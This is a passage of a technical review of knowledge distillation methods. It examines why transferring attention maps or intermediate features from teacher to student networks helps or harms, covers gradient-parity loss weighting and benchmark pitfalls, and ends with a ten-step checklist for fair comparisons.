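To find the source of the harm, Qin and colleagues started students from only some of a teacher's weights and then trained the whole network. With the small DINOv2 as teacher, accuracy was 65.3% from a random start, 63.7% with the teacher's attention weights and 69.2% with its feed-forward weights. The feed-forward weights also helped with the two other teachers in this test, CLIP and DeiT, while the attention weights alone helped only with DeiT. These results suggest that attention is the source, although the DINOv2 attention weights did help when the student also started from the feed-forward weights trained alongside them, raising accuracy by 1.8 points to 71.0%.

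No single layer or part of the attention block explained the failure. Transferring the attention of only the first or last few layers never raised DINOv2's student above the baseline. Transferring the queries, keys or values alone was worse than transferring the whole attention pattern, and transferring the values gave the worst result, 15.9 points below the baseline.

The researchers then compared the distilled student's maps with the teacher's, layer by layer. In the first nine of the 12 layers, the Kullback–Leibler divergence was below 0.01, a nearly perfect match. In the last three, it jumped to between 1.3 and 2.7 for both the class token and the patch tokens. CLIP and BEiT v2 produced similar jumps.

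All four harmful families have parts that the standard student lacks. The DINOv2 teachers use LayerScale, which multiplies each channel of a block's output by a learned factor before adding it to the token. CLIP normalises the tokens once more before the first layer. BEiT v2 has LayerScale and a relative position bias, which adds to each attention score a learned number that depends on where the two patches lie relative to each other. Qin and colleagues added the missing parts to the student, with random starting values and no weights from the teacher:

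| Teacher and student | Copy | Distillation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DINOv2-S, standard student | −3.2 | −1.5 |
| DINOv2-S, with LayerScale | +13.7 | +10.2 |
| BEiT v2-B, standard student | −4.5 | −1.7 |
| BEiT v2-B, with LayerScale only | −2.1 | −1.3 |
| BEiT v2-B, with position bias only | −1.3 | −0.8 |
| BEiT v2-B, with both | +17.9 | +10.2 |

The repair also worked for CLIP and for DINOv2 with registers, and the jump in the last layers disappeared in the three families where the researchers measured it. Without a teacher, the added parts lowered the small student's accuracy from 63.1% to 60.1%. The gains in the table are relative to that lower baseline, so DINOv2's distilled student ended about 7 points above the standard student, not 10.

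Qin and colleagues conclude that attention transfers only when student and teacher have matching architectures. The repair is convincing evidence that the missing parts matter, but their explanation, that the standard student computes attention along a different pathway, does not fit LayerScale well. LayerScale acts on the output of a linear layer, so an ordinary layer can absorb it. With s for the learned factors,

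$$s \odot (Wh + b) = (\text{diag}(s)\,W)\,h + s \odot b$$

where ⊙ means multiplication channel by channel. A standard student can therefore compute everything that a student with LayerScale can. For the DINOv2 teachers, the mismatch must affect how the student learns rather than what it can represent. Relative position bias is different, because a standard transformer generally has no exact equivalent.

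The poor match in the last layers is probably a symptom of the student's poor performance rather than its cause. When the small student distilled only the first nine layers of DINOv2 and learned the last three freely, it finished 3.2 points below the baseline, which was worse than when it distilled all 12. Giving the last three layers ten times the weight lowered the result further, to 8.6 points below the baseline. The early attention maps were evidently harmful on their own, even though the fully distilled student had matched them almost perfectly.

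### Other explanations for the harm

Qin and colleagues tested whether the cross-entropy loss was unsuitable by replacing it with mean squared error, the Jensen–Shannon divergence (a symmetric relative of Kullback–Leibler) and absolute differences. With each replacement, a higher weight on the loss helped the students of DeiT and DINO more and hurt the students of the two DINOv2 teachers more.

The researchers also looked for a shared feature in how the harmful teachers were trained, but each factor they considered also appeared in teachers that helped. CLIP learned from captioned images, as did SigLIP 2. BEiT v2 learned to fill in missing patches, as did MAE and iBOT. DINOv2 used data from outside ImageNet, as did SAM. These counterexamples rule out each factor as the sole cause, but not a combination of them. A direct test of LayerScale's role would train the same teacher with and without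 it, which the researchers leave for future work.

The maps were not obviously worse either. One measure of their quality is how well the class token's attention outlines the main object. DINO scored 79.9 on this measure, DINOv2 69.8, CLIP 68.9 and DeiT 51.6, although DeiT was one of the most helpful teachers. The repair raised accuracy for all three students tested, but it improved the outlines for DINOv2's student and worsened them for the other two.

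Full-feature matching was more robust to the architectural mismatch than attention distillation. With a base-sized DINOv2 and the standard student, feature matching gained 1.7 points while attention distillation lost 2.3. After the mismatch was repaired, attention distillation gained 9.5 points and feature matching 5.1. Attention maps can therefore be the better signal when the architectures match, but they are not necessarily the safer one when the teacher's design is unfamiliar.

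A follow-up, *Copy the Same, Distill the Difference* (Qin, Yang and colleagues, 2026), increased the mismatch by replacing the student's softmax attention with mechanisms that need less computation, growing in proportion to the number of tokens. Copying attention weights from five pre-trained teachers into base-sized students with four such mechanisms changed ImageNet accuracy by between −1.6 and +0.8 points. Copying the feed-forward weights brought most of the benefit of pre-training. Distillation could still transfer the attention, provided that the loss compared the outputs of the attention blocks instead of their maps. *RADLADS*, the language-model conversion method described earlier, also matches these outputs.

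The feed-forward results also weaken Li and colleagues' suggestion that pre-trained features are seldom needed. In the weight-copying test with DeiT, copying only the feed-forward weights gained 11.7 points, while copying only the attention weights gained 5.7. That test was short, and the ImageNet results suggest that a student with enough labels and time may learn equally good features without inheriting them. With less training, inheriting the features helped more.

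### Smaller students

Nearly all of these students were as large as their teachers and inherited pre-training from them, so the results do not show whether transferring self-attention maps helps to compress a network.

A smaller student raises a practical problem first, because its maps may differ from the teacher's in number and size. Wang, Yang and van de Weijer (2022), in *Attention Distillation*, matched only the class token's row in the last layer. If the teacher had more patches, they resized its row by interpolation. If it had more heads, they merged the heads of each network by multiplying their weights:

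$$a_j \propto \Big(\prod_h a_j^h\Big)^{1/T}$$

They describe this as highlighting the strongest attention, but a product favours patches on which the heads agree. Suppose two heads give three patches the weights (0.80, 0.10, 0.10) and (0.01, 0.10, 0.89). The products are 0.008, 0.010 and 0.089, so the first patch ranks last although one head put most of its attention there. A plain average would rank it second.

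Their student, a ViT-T with 5.7 million parameters, learned without labels from a teacher with 22 million. A linear classifier on the student's features reached 71.9% accuracy on ImageNet, almost equal to the 72.2% of a ViT-T trained with labels. But the student also learned to match the teacher's final class token through a projector, so we cannot tell from this accuracy how much the attention maps contributed.

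Attention transfer showed no clear benefit in a comparison with separate controls. Kumar, Gondi and colleagues (2026), in *Lightweight Vision Transformer Compression for On-Device Plant Disease Detection*, compressed a ViT-B with 86 million parameters into a student with 5.5 million that recognises a chilli plant disease. On 760 pictures from new villages and phones, the average accuracy over three runs was 96.58% with labels alone, 96.27% with logit distillation, 96.18% with features added and 96.71% with attention maps added. The students trained with attention maps beat those trained with labels alone by 0.13 points, or one picture, but their accuracy varied by about a point between runs.

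This was a weak test of attention transfer, because the teacher's accuracy (95.13%) was lower than that of the student trained without a teacher, and the attention term was tiny. Each row of an attention map has 197 weights that sum to one, so the squared differences between two rows add up to at most 2, and their mean is at most 2/197 ≈ 0.01. Assuming the loss averages over all entries, as is usual, the whole term is at most about 0.003 after multiplying by its loss weight of 0.3.

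Jeon, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Shallow-π*, found small gains in a model that controls a robot from camera images and written instructions. They cut its 18 layers to nine, six or four and measured the share of simulated tasks that the student completed:

| Student | Correct actions only | With the teacher's outputs | With outputs and attention |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 9 layers | 95.4% | 96.2% | 96.8% |
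| 6 layers | 93.0% | 93.9% | 94.6% |
| 4 layers | 92.3% | 93.9% | 94.2% |

Adding attention transfer to output distillation improved results by 0.3 to 0.7 points, but there is no measure of variation between runs. These students started from a selection of the teacher's layers and kept its width, unlike a narrow student that starts from scratch.

The loss compared only how the tokens that represent the robot's actions attend to the image and text. When Jeon and colleagues matched the attention of all tokens, success fell to 0% with nine layers, 61.5% with six and 0% with four. They think matching all tokens constrains the student too much and disturbs what it inherited. The erratic results suggest that training became unstable, and the paper does not report trying a lower loss weight.

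The largest gains come from language models. In *Improving Reasoning Capabilities in Small Models through Mixture-of-Layers Distillation with Stepwise Attention*, Chen, Sheng and colleagues (2026) trained students on step-by-step solutions written by a large model. For each step, they added up the attention from its tokens to each key term, such as a number in a maths problem. A solution with five steps and 13 numbers gives a 5 × 13 table for any model, however it splits text into tokens. The student learned to match a weighted combination of these tables from the teacher's layers.

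The baseline here uses the same written solutions and the same loss without the attention term. Llama3-8B taught GPT-2 Large, which has 774 million parameters, and Qwen2.5-32B taught TinyLlama, which has 1.1 billion:

| Test | GPT-2 Large, baseline | With attention | TinyLlama, baseline | With attention |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SVAMP (maths) | 48.0% | 49.5% | 59.5% | 68.5% |
| SingleEq (maths) | 36.1% | 39.8% | 48.1% | 51.8% |
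| ASDiv (maths) | 30.3% | 32.2% | 33.5% | 43.3% |
| GSM8K (maths) | 12.4% | 15.1% | 13.8% | 16.9% |
| CommonsenseQA | 19.1% | 21.0% | 28.9% | 30.3% |

Every score rose, including on the three maths tests that supplied no training questions. GPT-2's result on CommonsenseQA means little, since guessing among the test's five options would give 20%. The other results are the best evidence among these studies that a much smaller student can learn something from its teacher's self-attention that it doesn't learn from the teacher's written answers.

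It may not be specific to one teacher, however. When PaLM-540B wrote the solutions and Llama3-8B supplied only the attention, GPT-2's average on the first three maths tests rose from 36.4% to 39.3%. This was slightly more than the rise from 38.1% to 40.5% when Llama3-8B supplied both. The student may have learned only to attend to the right numbers at each step, which many competent models could have taught it.

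## Choosing the layer, the loss weight and the comparison

Many reported differences between distillation methods are smaller than one percentage point, and changing the random seed can shift results by that much. A feature or attention loss also requires choosing a layer and a loss weight, and a poor choice of either can make a useful method look ineffective. In August 2026, Balachandran and Prashant tried to isolate what such a loss adds to logit distillation.

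### One change at a time

All six students learned from the same ResNet-50 teacher on CIFAR-100. The teacher has 23.7 million parameters and 78.54% accuracy. Five students were small ResNets with 16, 20, 24, 32 or 48 channels in the first stage (the width w), and the sixth was a MobileNetV2. Each student had two logit distillation runs with the same seed, initial weights and schedule. Only the second run added the feature loss.

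If X and Y are the accuracies with and without the feature loss, the variance of the difference is

$$\text{Var}(X-Y) = \text{Var}(X) + \text{Var}(Y) - 2\,\text{Cov}(X,Y)$$

Pairing therefore reduces the noise to the extent that a lucky starting point helps both runs. Balachandran and Prashant put the variation between runs at 0.3 to 0.5 points. If these are standard deviations, the difference between two independent runs would have a standard deviation of 0.42 to 0.71 points. The standard deviation of the paired differences was 0.35 or less, so pairing probably removed some of the noise.

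The attention loss compared activation attention maps at three depths. The hint loss used one middle layer and scaled the features at each position to unit length.

| Loss added to logit distillation | Student | Pairs | Mean change in accuracy | Pairs with lower accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hint | ResNets | 12 | −1.18 points | 12 |
| Hint | MobileNetV2 | 3 | −0.39 points | 3 |
| Attention maps | ResNets | 15 | −0.25 points | 11 |
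| Attention maps | MobileNetV2 | 3 | +0.62 points | 0 |

Across three seeds, the effect of attention transfer correlated only weakly with student size (r = 0.31, p = 0.27). It had seemed to suit larger students with the first seed, when the changes for the five ResNets, from narrowest to widest, were −0.34, −0.74, −0.48, +0.15 and 0.00 points. With the other two seeds included, the widest student's average change fell to −0.24 points.

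Among the four ResNets of equal depth, the hint reduced accuracy more as width increased, with the drop reaching 1.64 points at w = 32. If a shortage of channels had caused the harm, it would have decreased with width. Balachandran and Prashant suggest that a wider student's projector constrains more directions at once. However, the hint's share of the total loss also rose with width, and their data cannot separate the two explanations.

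The attention results are the clearest evidence that matching the teacher closely does not necessarily make the student more accurate. On selected images, attention transfer reduced the error between the student's attention map and the teacher's about 32-fold, from 0.00726 to 0.000228. Yet the w = 48 student was still 0.24 points less accurate than with logit distillation alone. The 32-fold figure overstates the typical improvement, because images were selected only if the error fell by at least 85%. But the map was closer on all 2,025 images in the pool, so the matching clearly succeeded. Every network compared had classified those images correctly, so they cannot be used to test whether a better map corrects mistakes.

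The study covers one dataset, one teacher and one schedule, with two or three seeds for most comparisons. It has no validation split, so the early trials that set the temperature and the balance between the loss terms probably relied on test accuracy. MobileNetV2 is the only student that is not a ResNet, but its matched layers also differ from those of the other students, so its gain from attention transfer may have causes other than its architecture.

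### Faults that raise no error message

Balachandran and Prashant also describe several mistakes that let training run normally but made the comparison invalid. Their first hint loss was a squared error on unnormalised features. When they froze the student and trained only the projector, this loss still fell from 0.175 to 0.0073, mainly because the projector could shrink its output towards zero.

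Suppose the teacher's features at one position are (0.1, 0) and the projector outputs (0.4, −0.3). The squared error is 0.3² + 0.3² = 0.18. If the projector's weights shrink to zero, it outputs (0, 0) for every picture and the error falls to 0.01. Scaling both vectors to length one stops the projector from reducing the error by shrinking its output. The teacher's vector becomes (1, 0) and the projector's becomes (0.8, −0.6), with a squared distance of 0.4. Shrinking the projector's output to (0.04, −0.03) before scaling leaves that distance unchanged.

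Even with normalisation, a projector with a bias term can still take a shortcut by outputting the teacher's average direction for every picture. Comparing the hint loss with the loss of the best constant output is therefore more useful than comparing it with zero.

Two other mistakes changed the scale of a loss. The attention loss summed the squared differences over a 32 × 32 map when it should have averaged them, which made it 1,024 times too large. The normalised hint loss averaged over 512 channels when it should have summed, which made it 512 times too small. At a loss weight of 3, the second mistake gives an effective weight of about 0.006, and a researcher could easily conclude that hints have no effect. Anyone reusing a published loss weight therefore needs the exact formula, including whether it sums or averages.

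The student's architecture can matter more than any of these choices. The standard MobileNetV2 shrinks a 32 × 32 picture to a grid of 2 × 2 positions. Keeping the grid at 8 × 8 raised the accuracy it reached without a teacher from 68.72% to 73.25%, a gain about twice the 2.22 points that logit distillation then added. In *Student Capacity Moderates Knowledge Distillation Effectiveness*, Yaşar (2026) found the same problem in ResNets on CIFAR-10. First layers designed for ImageNet lowered their accuracy by 5.5 to 7.2 points, while the largest gain from distillation was 0.21 points.

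### Gradient parity

A loss weight of 1,000 may be mild for one student and overwhelming for another. To compare them, Balachandran and Prashant computed the weight at which the feature loss and the distillation loss have gradients of equal length:

$$\beta^* = \frac{\lVert \nabla_\theta L_{\text{KD}}\rVert_2}{\lVert \nabla_\theta L_{\text{aux}}\rVert_2}$$

Here θ stands for the student's weights, without the projector's, and $L_{\text{aux}}$ is the feature or attention loss before any weighting. The calculation takes two backward passes on the first batch:

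1. Compute the distillation loss, run the backward pass, and record the length of the gradient over all the student's weights.
2. Clear the gradients and do the same for the unweighted feature loss, on the same batch and with the same student weights.
3. Divide the first length by the second.

Suppose the attention gradient has a length of 0.02 and the other gradient a length of 1.7. The two are equal when the attention loss has a weight of 1.7/0.02 = 85, which is about the parity value they measured for attention transfer on the narrowest ResNet. Their default weight of 1,000 is 11.8 times parity and scales the attention gradient to a length of 20. The same weight was 6.8 times parity for the w = 48 student and 5.2 times for MobileNetV2.

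The result depends on which weights the calculation includes, because a hint in the middle of the network sends no gradient to the layers above it. If the distillation gradient of 1.7 is made up of 0.8 in the lower layers and 1.5 in the upper ones (0.8² + 1.5² = 1.7²), parity in the lower layers alone is at 0.8/0.02 = 40. For a hint, computing parity over the shared layers as well is therefore worthwhile.

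A term's share of the total loss is a poor guide to the length of its gradient. The attention term began at about 18% of the loss for every ResNet width, but its gradient was about 7 times as long as the other gradient for one student and 12 times for another. Replacing the Kullback–Leibler divergence with cross-entropy even lowers the feature term's share without affecting training, because it adds a constant to the distillation loss and leaves every gradient unchanged.

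Parity does not identify the best weight. These are the results of attention transfer on the narrowest ResNet:

| Loss weight | Multiple of parity | Change in accuracy | Seeds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 0.12 | +0.07 points | 3 |
| 100 | 1.2 | −0.14 points | 1 |
| 1,000 | 11.8 | −0.40 points | 3 |
| 10,000 | 118 | −6.78 points | 1 |

With the first seed alone, the lowest weight appeared to gain 0.42 points. No weight clearly helped this student, so the default weight was not the only reason attention transfer failed. Differences in strength don't fully explain MobileNetV2's gain either, because the w = 48 student had a similar multiple of parity and lost accuracy.

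The direction of the gradients matters as well as their length. Let m be the multiple of parity and φ the angle between the two gradients. A small step along the combined gradient lowers the distillation loss in proportion to

$$\langle g_{\text{KD}},\; g_{\text{KD}} + \beta\, g_{\text{aux}}\rangle = \lVert g_{\text{KD}}\rVert^2\,(1 + m\cos\varphi)$$

This is negative when cos φ is below −1/m. At parity, the step never raises the distillation loss, however much the gradients conflict. At 11.8 times parity, the step raises it once the cosine falls below −0.085, an angle of only about 95°.

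In *MoKD*, Hayder, Cheraghian and colleagues (2025) use "gradient conflict" to mean a negative inner product between the task and distillation gradients, and "gradient dominance" to mean a large difference in their lengths. They found both in an object-detection method, where the task gradient dominated. The lengths also varied during training, so a ratio measured on the first batch can soon be out of date. Their method recomputes the weights at every step, dividing each gradient by its loss and then choosing the weights that give the shortest weighted average. This can reverse the imbalance, because if the scaled gradients are perpendicular and one is ten times as long as the other, the longer one contributes a tenth as much as the shorter.

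A similarity loss can hurt performance even when its gradient partly aligns with that of the supervised loss. In the multilingual speech recogniser, Liu, Moratelli and colleagues measured a cosine of about 0.09 between the two gradients, but the similarity loss still made English recognition worse.

### Does the layer matter?

Earlier results from image networks suggest that the choice of layer matters. Hints nearer the output passed on more of the teacher's colour invariance. Vision transformers gained from matching the first layers and lost from matching the last. Language models seem less sensitive to the choice. In *Revisiting Intermediate-Layer Matching in Knowledge Distillation*, Yu, Wen and Mou (2025) distilled 12-layer transformers into three-layer students and deliberately tried unsuitable layer pairings. The table gives accuracy on MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from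 another. All the students also learned from the teacher's outputs.

| Teacher layers matched | Student with random initial weights | Student with weights copied from the teacher |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 63.2% | 77.4% |
| In order | 72.5% | 79.7% |
| In reverse order | 69.3% | 79.2% |
| Middle layer for every student layer | 74.0% | 79.4% |
| In random order | 71.2% | 79.3% |

Matching the layers in reverse order still provided most of the gain. The choice of layer pairing made little difference when the student started from copied weights, but scores varied by nearly five points across pairings when it started from random ones. In one text-generation task, every pairing made the randomly initialised student worse.

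Yu, Wen and Mou explain this with angles. If the student's features are at (0, 0) and those of two teacher layers are at (10, 1) and (10, −1), the directions from the student to the two layers have a cosine similarity of 0.98, so matching either layer moves the student almost the same way. If the student later reaches (10, 0), the two directions are opposite. By this geometry, the choice of layer should matter more as the student's features get closer to the teacher's, but their experiments do not test this.

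Their design also suggests a simple control: matching the student to an unsuitable layer of the same teacher. If the student improves just as much, the gain does not come from anything specific to the chosen layer.

### The benchmark behind many comparisons

Much of the case against feature matching comes from *Contrastive Representation Distillation* (Tian, Krishnan and Isola, 2019), which compared a dozen methods on 13 teacher–student pairs on CIFAR-100. Later papers often reuse its figures, as Liu, Kan and colleagues did in their collection of CIFAR-100 accuracies. When each method was combined with the labels but not with logit distillation, hints and activation attention maps each beat logit distillation in only one of the 13 pairs. The paper's own method, a contrastive loss on the last features, beat logit distillation in all 13.

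It is less often mentioned that adding a hint or attention loss to logit distillation usually helped:

| Teacher → student | Logit distillation | With hint | With attention maps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WRN-40-2 → WRN-16-2 | 74.92% | 75.12% | 75.32% |
| ResNet-110 → ResNet-20 | 70.67% | 70.67% | 70.97% |
| ResNet-32x4 → ResNet-8x4 | 73.33% | 74.66% | 74.53% |
| VGG-13 → VGG-8 | 72.98% | 73.22% | 73.48% |
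| VGG-13 → MobileNetV2 | 67.37% | 66.90% | 65.13% |
| ResNet-50 → VGG-8 | 73.81% | 73.24% | 74.01% |
| ResNet-32x4 → ShuffleNetV2 | 74.45% | 75.15% | 75.39% |

Hints helped in four pairs and hurt in two, so the uniformly negative result for hints in the 2026 study is not a general rule. Attention maps helped in six pairs but lowered MobileNetV2's accuracy by more than two points. They helped MobileNetV2 in the 2026 study, so their effect evidently does not depend on the architecture alone. The MobileNetV2 in the older study had half the usual width and reached only 64.60% when trained on labels alone, compared with 73.25% for the one in the 2026 study.

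The loss weights limit what we can conclude from the benchmark. The researchers took them from the original papers where possible and otherwise tuned them on the WRN-40-2 and WRN-16-2 pair, then used 100 for hints and 1,000 for attention maps with every student. As gradient parity shows, the same weight could have affected some students much more strongly than others.

The ranking also depends on whether the student will be used for its original task or its features will be reused for another. With VGG-13 as its teacher, the hint-trained MobileNetV2 reached 64.14% on CIFAR-100, less than the same network trained on labels alone. But when the researchers froze the networks and trained a new linear classifier for STL-10, the hint-trained student's features gave 66.9%, compared with 66.3% after logit distillation and 64.2% after training on labels alone.

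### Choosing settings without the test set

Yaşar shows how the selection procedure can reverse the ranking of two methods. The first version of the study chose settings and checkpoints by test accuracy and found logit distillation consistently better than feature matching. The second version made those choices on 5,000 held-out training images and ran each final setting with five seeds. In that version, feature matching did slightly better than logit distillation in all four ResNet pairs on CIFAR-10. Compared with training on labels alone, feature matching raised accuracy by 0.10 to 0.21 points, while logit distillation changed it by between −0.08 and +0.08 points. None of these changes was statistically significant after correction for the eight comparisons.

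Yaşar at first blamed the poor results for feature matching on a bug that left the projector out of gradient clipping, which limits the length of each update. Putting the bug back under the new procedure made no measurable difference. The way to check whether a bug caused a result is to rerun the experiment with and without it.

Choosing settings on the test set can easily create effects of this size. Suppose nine settings are equally good and each measured accuracy has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.15 points. The highest-scoring of the nine will on average score 0.22 points too high. With three settings, the excess is only 0.13 points, so the method with more settings to try has an unfair advantage.

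### Do logit losses hold feature matching back?

Cooper, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Logit-Based Losses Limit the Effectiveness of Feature Knowledge Distillation* that the problem is the losses on the logits, including the ordinary label loss, rather than the feature loss. They think logit losses carry less detailed information and prevent the student from fully learning the teacher's features. Their method therefore trains the student's backbone (every layer up to the last matched one) with the feature loss alone. The label loss trains only the classifier on top, and its gradient doesn't pass into the backbone.

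This makes the choice of teacher layers critical. They score each layer by

$$Q = S + \sqrt{I\,E}$$

where S is the average similarity of features within a class minus the average similarity between classes. I is higher when features vary within a class and spread over many dimensions, and E is higher when they are no larger than they need to be to stay apart. The method matches the four teacher layers with the highest scores, which in the convolutional teachers mostly lie close together in the later part of the network. With the usual choice, one layer from the end of each stage, training without logit losses failed in six of 12 cases. For the VGG pair on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, however, the usual layers worked better than the selected ones.

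Across four teacher-student pairs and three datasets, the method beat existing approaches by up to 15% in accuracy. Most students trained for only 50 passes through the training data, without augmentation, but the method still led when the convolutional baselines trained for 240 passes, and also when all methods used augmentation.

Removing the logit losses works only if something else trains the output layer. *Teacher Supervision over Representation Equivalence Classes* (2026) tested this with a pre-trained language model of 0.5 billion parameters as the student and one of 1.5 billion as the teacher. The student's perplexity was 21.15 at the start and 20.77 after logit distillation. With feature matching alone, it exceeded a million, because the features changed while the output layer received no gradient and stayed fitted to the old ones. Using both losses gave 20.94, slightly worse than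 logits alone. Cooper and colleagues avoid this problem by training the classifier on labels.

Their results are compatible with those of Balachandran and Prashant. The 2026 study found that adding a hint to logit distillation makes the student worse, while the other study found that a student trained with both feature and logit losses improves when the logit losses are removed. Conflicting gradients in the backbone would explain both findings. The 2026 study never trained a backbone on features alone, so it doesn't show whether such a student would beat a well-trained logit student.

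There are reasons to doubt that it would. Cooper and colleagues' best MobileNetV2 reached 73.36% on CIFAR-100, while Balachandran and Prashant's reached 73.25% with no teacher and 75.47% with logit distillation. The teachers and schedules differ, but the comparison suggests that Cooper and colleagues' baselines were weak. Their ResNet-34 teacher also keeps an early pooling layer designed for ImageNet, which is part of the design that lowered the accuracy of Yaşar's networks by several points. In *Contrastive Representation Distillation*, adding logit distillation to hint-trained students raised accuracy in all seven pairs, by 1.2 to 2.8 points. The label loss trained those students' backbones throughout, so this result counts against only part of the argument.

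A direct test would train the same student in three ways, each tuned on validation images: with logits alone, with logits and features, and with features alone plus a separately trained classifier.

### A checklist for a fair comparison

1. Fix the architecture first. Check the size of the feature maps at every stage, and compare the accuracy without a teacher with published results for the same network.
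2. Set aside validation images for every choice of layer, loss weight, temperature and checkpoint. Give each method a similar number of settings to try.
3. Tune logit distillation and use it as the baseline. Start each feature or attention run from the same seed and initial weights as its baseline run.
4. Choose a layer by what the student should learn, and add a run that matches an unsuitable layer of the same teacher.
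5. Write down the exact loss, including what it sums and what it averages. Test the code on small inputs with a known answer. Identical features should give zero, and with unit-length vectors, perpendicular features should give a squared distance of 2.
6. Freeze the student and train the projector alone. If the loss falls almost as far as in normal training, it says little about the student.
7. Compute gradient parity over several batches, for the whole student and for the layers that the feature loss reaches. Try weights of about 0.1, 1 and 10 times parity, and measure the lengths and the angle again later in training.
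8. Run enough seeds for the effect in question. If paired differences have a standard deviation of 0.3 points, the 95% confidence interval is about ±0.75 points with three seeds, ±0.37 with five and ±0.21 with ten.
9. If the feature loss does not help, train the backbone on features alone and the classifier separately, to find out whether the two losses conflict.
10. Use the test set once, at the end. Report the average paired difference with its interval, every run that failed, and the student's agreement with the teacher alongside its accuracy.
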